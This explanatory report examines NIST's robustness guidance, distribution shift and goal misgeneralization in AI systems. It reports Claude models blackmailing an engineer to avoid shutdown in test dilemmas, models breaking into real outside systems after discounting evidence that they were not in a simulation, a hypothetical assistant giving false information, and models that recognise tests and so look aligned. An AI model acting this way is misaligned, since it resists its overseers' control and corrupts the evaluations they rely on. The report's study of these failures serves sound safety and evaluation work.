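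Accuracy still fell under these shifts, but the models that did better on familiar data generally did better on the new data too. The paper proves that this happens in a simple case with two classes of data and a shift in a random direction. If the line has a slope of 0.7, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on the new data, and a model with 95% gets about 88%. The proof requires the shift to be independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, the pattern may not hold.

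The relation also broke down in one medical dataset. On images of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data.

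The strongest evidence for NIST's remark comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows a medical finding and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system outside the training data. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new images correlated at 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images on which it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In a dataset of online comments, the correlation was also negative for about half of the new examples.

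Because the researchers searched for unfavorable subsets, their result doesn't show how often a hospital would receive such a mix of patients. But chance is an unlikely explanation, since they chose the subsets using some models and checked them on others, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result either, because the hardest images showed almost no correlation. In one dataset of drawings and photographs, they found a clearly negative correlation for only 6% of the new images.

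Benchmark design may explain why the tension seemed rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo argue that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in spurious correlations that do the most harm. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise reports that earlier datasets covered a narrow range of covariate and concept shift.

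NIST is therefore right to say only "can be." Improving accuracy on familiar data usually improves average accuracy on new data, but it can make a model worse for a large group of people. A buyer who compares models only by overall scores could choose the wrong one for that group.

### Language models and consistency

For a large language model, the distribution P is uncertain because the training data cover much of the internet and outsiders rarely know what the data contain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found a related problem in image models, where standard shift benchmarks were too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because similar images had appeared in their training data.

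Researchers can still name the change they are testing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that develop fixes for unwanted behavior in language models. The study tests whether each fix generalizes to a changed scenario, domain or format. It uses new games from the same benchmark for power-seeking and a different dataset for false statements. For prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to hijack a model, it uses a setting where the model has tools. A fix that works in new games may still fail in a new format, so a report that it "generalizes" should name the kind of change.

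*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, reversed the social norms that the models had to follow, which made the old answers wrong. In 56 of the 57 cases that a model had passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones. But the benchmark states the norms explicitly, so this result shows that the models can follow a rule they are given, which is easier than noticing an unannounced change.

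Even small changes can expose failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

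Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more relevant for an automated process that runs without review, where one wrong answer can spoil the result. In NIST's terms, it mainly measures reliability, and the variants add a small element of robustness.

The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. An organization that uses a model only for text therefore faces a different risk from one that uses it to read photographs, even if both rely on the same overall score.

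## The view from alignment research: a system can stay capable and pursue the wrong goal

In the failures described so far, systems perform worse. The bus app's error grows in snow, and the sepsis model misses patients. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their designers intend, consider it more dangerous when a system keeps all its skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

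*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in new conditions because it capably pursues a different goal. If it earns little because it gets stuck or acts at random, its capabilities have failed instead.

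*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behavior. A system has a goal in some setting if its behavior there amounts to performing a task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. It counts as pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting only if, with quick adjustment, it could also do the intended task there; otherwise it lacks the skill.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this problem, called goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want. A company that wants helpful conversations but rewards its chatbot for long ones has misspecified the goal. Correcting the reward would fix the misspecification, but it would not rule out goal misgeneralization.

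### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random and tested the agents without further training.

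The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but they generally ignored the coin. In every training level, moving right and getting the coin had led to the same place, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. The researchers also made the wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

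Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and report exact rates. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 changed levels. That looks like partial success, but a crude program that always moves right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent probably owed its small advantage to avoiding obstacles, and it picked up most coins by running into them. Shah and colleagues found the same thing in another way: their agent scored almost as well when they made the coin invisible. (Armstrong and colleagues scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so these rates do not apply directly to the original experiment.)

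Suppose two teams evaluate such an agent. One measures how often it completes a level by reaching the right end, and the other counts coins. On the training levels, their results are the same. On the changed levels, the first team reports that the agent is robust because it still gets past the monsters to the end, while the second reports a failure because it collects only 59% of the coins. The second team still needs the crude program for comparison, or it could mistake that result for a moderate loss of skill.

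The CoinRun experiment was an early demonstration of goal misgeneralization in small agents playing a simple game. It showed that the problem can occur, but did not measure how often it occurs in larger systems.

### Why a wrong goal can be worse than a breakdown

Langosco and colleagues argue that while an incompetent agent causes accidents, a capable one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach far worse states. Shah and colleagues give an example from an agent that was not designed to demonstrate the problem. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at first. In training, a partner program often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

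The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the partner and kept losing points at wrong spheres, although its inputs included the reward it was receiving. It scored far worse than random movement, which usually earns 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. The agent lost more points with the bad partner, even though the upside-down view did more damage to its skill.

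A system can also create the new conditions itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed the monsters that ran into them. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem. A test much shorter than real use could therefore miss the failure, even if it is otherwise realistic.

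The usual remedy for poor performance, a better model of the world, would help the bus app handle snow, but it may not help a system with the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what earns reward. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

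More capable systems could also harm the people in charge of them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that is meant to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers but learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants. During the pandemic, the user asks for a video call, and the assistant argues for a restaurant and gives false information about the risk of infection. In their most extreme case, a system behaves well throughout training only because it would be shut down for behaving badly, so its test scores match those of a system with the intended goal.

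These last cases are hypothetical, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their experiments to produce the failure. The argument is therefore strong on the failure's possible severity but weak on its likelihood, and an organization needs to know both to rank its risks.

### Whether "level of performance" captures the failure

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent that misgeneralizes its goal earns low reward in the new conditions. NIST's definition of robustness, which requires a system to maintain its "level of performance", therefore captures this failure if the organization can measure the intended goal correctly. In CoinRun, it can count the coins the agent collects. There is no such count for an assistant that writes software or gives advice, so an organization may rely on user ratings or completed tasks, which can stay high while the system does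 something unintended.

A drop in the score also doesn't show whether the system lost its capability or pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by asking whether an agent's path looks more like pursuing some goal or like a set of fixed reactions. In a small grid, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 6.7% to paths from an agent that had lost its way. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large, complex environments, so organizations cannot yet use it as a routine test.

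Some machine learning researchers would call this an ordinary spurious correlation. The CoinRun agent relied on the right end of the level just as an image classifier relies on grass to recognize cows. Shah and colleagues largely agree about the cause. They reinterpret several known classifier failures as goal misgeneralization, including a skin cancer model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Langosco and colleagues also connect their result to underspecification. The usual remedy of more varied training data worked here too, and the failure became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

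The reply is right about the cause, but the consequences still differ. A classifier with a bad shortcut gives a wrong label, while an agent with one can take a long series of actions that each move it further in the wrong direction. The remedy also requires someone to know which features to vary. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered, and more mazes with yellow lines would not have done so either.

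Sometimes a person can identify the intended goal with little effort. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's algorithm to find two candidate goals in the changed CoinRun levels without any new reward. The agent collected 71.70% of the coins after a person picked the right goal, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without that choice.

A defender of NIST could also say that the framework already covers the problem through construct validity, safe failure and the demand to minimize harm in unexpected settings. Each of these covers part of it:

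- A check on construct validity would tell the first CoinRun team that reaching the right end is not the same as getting the coin. But the second team's coin count has perfect construct validity, and it would still give the agent full credit on levels like those in training. The team also has to move the coin, which is a check on external validity.
- Safe failure usually needs a trigger, such as unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. The changed CoinRun levels contained the same objects as before, and the agent never lost its way. A fallback that waits for signs of confusion might not activate.
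- The demand to minimize harm clearly applies, since it concerns what happens to people and not how skilled the system is. It is the best answer to the claim that NIST's definition leaves out wrong goals. But it states a result and does not tell a team to look for other goals that would have earned the same reward.

NIST's definition of robustness is broad enough to cover goal misgeneralization, but the tests NIST suggests would reveal the problem only if a team happened to vary the right feature.

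### The Berkeley proposals

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to add this concern to the framework before NIST finished version 1.0. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) suggested that NIST develop ways to measure how well a system's behavior matches its designers' goals. They placed the idea under safety, following a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that treats specifying goals as separate from robustness.

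They did not ask NIST to include it in version 1.0. For that version they recommended only guidance that organizations could already act on and at least document. They listed measuring alignment with designers' goals as an idea for later, noting that it might need more research first. Their discussion also concerned misspecification more than misgeneralization. They suggested asking what perverse behavior a system's objective could encourage. That is a good question about a video service that maximizes viewing time, but it would not have exposed the problem in CoinRun, where the objective was sound.

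*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is Berkeley's own supplement to the AI RMF for developers of large, multi-purpose models. It names "mis-generalized goals" as a possible source of severe or catastrophic harm, citing both Langosco and Shah. It also advises developers to track important risks, including misspecified objectives, even if they cannot yet measure them, for example in a risk register (a running list of known risks).

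The profile does not put this advice under MEASURE 2.5:

| AI RMF outcome | What the 2025 profile adds or highlights |
|---|---|
| MAP 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts | Harm from misspecified objectives or misgeneralized goals |
| MEASURE 1.1, on choosing what to measure | Tracking serious risks that are hard to measure |
| MEASURE 2.5, on validity and generalizability | Construct validity and measures of robustness and reliability |
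| MEASURE 3.2, on risks without good metrics | A risk register for such risks |

The entry for MEASURE 2.5 refers readers to the advice under MEASURE 1.1 and lists some tests for advanced AI risks, but it does not mention goals. This omission makes sense because MEASURE 2.5 asks an organization to demonstrate something, and nobody has an accepted measure of a system's goals. But one team could then complete its record of a system's limits while another keeps the concern about goals in a separate register. A team could connect the two by listing, under MEASURE 2.5, other goals that fit the system's behavior in training and the changes that would distinguish them. For CoinRun, a single line such as "may have learned to move right; not tested with the coin elsewhere" would be enough.

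### How alignment training generalizes

By 2026, researchers could study the problem in commercial language models. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model can advance its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools and let it act by itself. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they found more misbehavior when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So a model may behave badly in new conditions even if it hasn't learned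 one consistent wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent had.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests. The sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Added training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
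| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data least resembled the test, because the person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Training on this data matched the best result with a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model did best overall in a broader automated assessment. Another approach used documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, and stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

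Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on dilemmas like those in a test can lower the test score without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models that did not have this training. An organization that cites such a score under MEASURE 2.5 should also record how closely the test resembles the training data.

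Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the final stage of training does not determine a model's values by itself. They first trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models applied different values in new situations. This is another example of underspecification, this time affecting values rather than accuracy.

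Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalize, but they ran most of their experiments on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested only a limited range of situations.

### When a model misjudges whether its surroundings are real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

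Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that they tried to conceal what they were doing. The models' skills carried over from simulated targets to real ones, and a test that counted only successful break-ins would have scored them well. The cases are still weaker evidence of a wrong goal than CoinRun, because the testers had given the models false information. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

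Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search for such cases covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It offers voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction.

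The opposite mistake is to trust a model's results on a test it has recognized as a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness." In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed "0% misaligned" in Anthropic's tests because it had recognized them as tests. The model had also been trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, which is a second reason to distrust its low blackmail score.

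Evaluation awareness can greatly distort test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

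A model's ability to recognize tests weakens the realistic testing that NIST suggests under MEASURE 2.3. The sepsis model computed its scores in the same way whether or not anyone was evaluating it, so a trial on real patients' records could give a fair indication of how it would perform in use. With a model that can recognize tests, a scenario that looks realistic to engineers may still contain clues that reveal it is a test. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 profile lists this ability as a risk under MAP 5.1 but does not mention it in its advice on MEASURE 2.3. Monitoring in real use under MEASURE 2.4 is less affected by this problem, though it may detect a harmful action only after the model has taken it.
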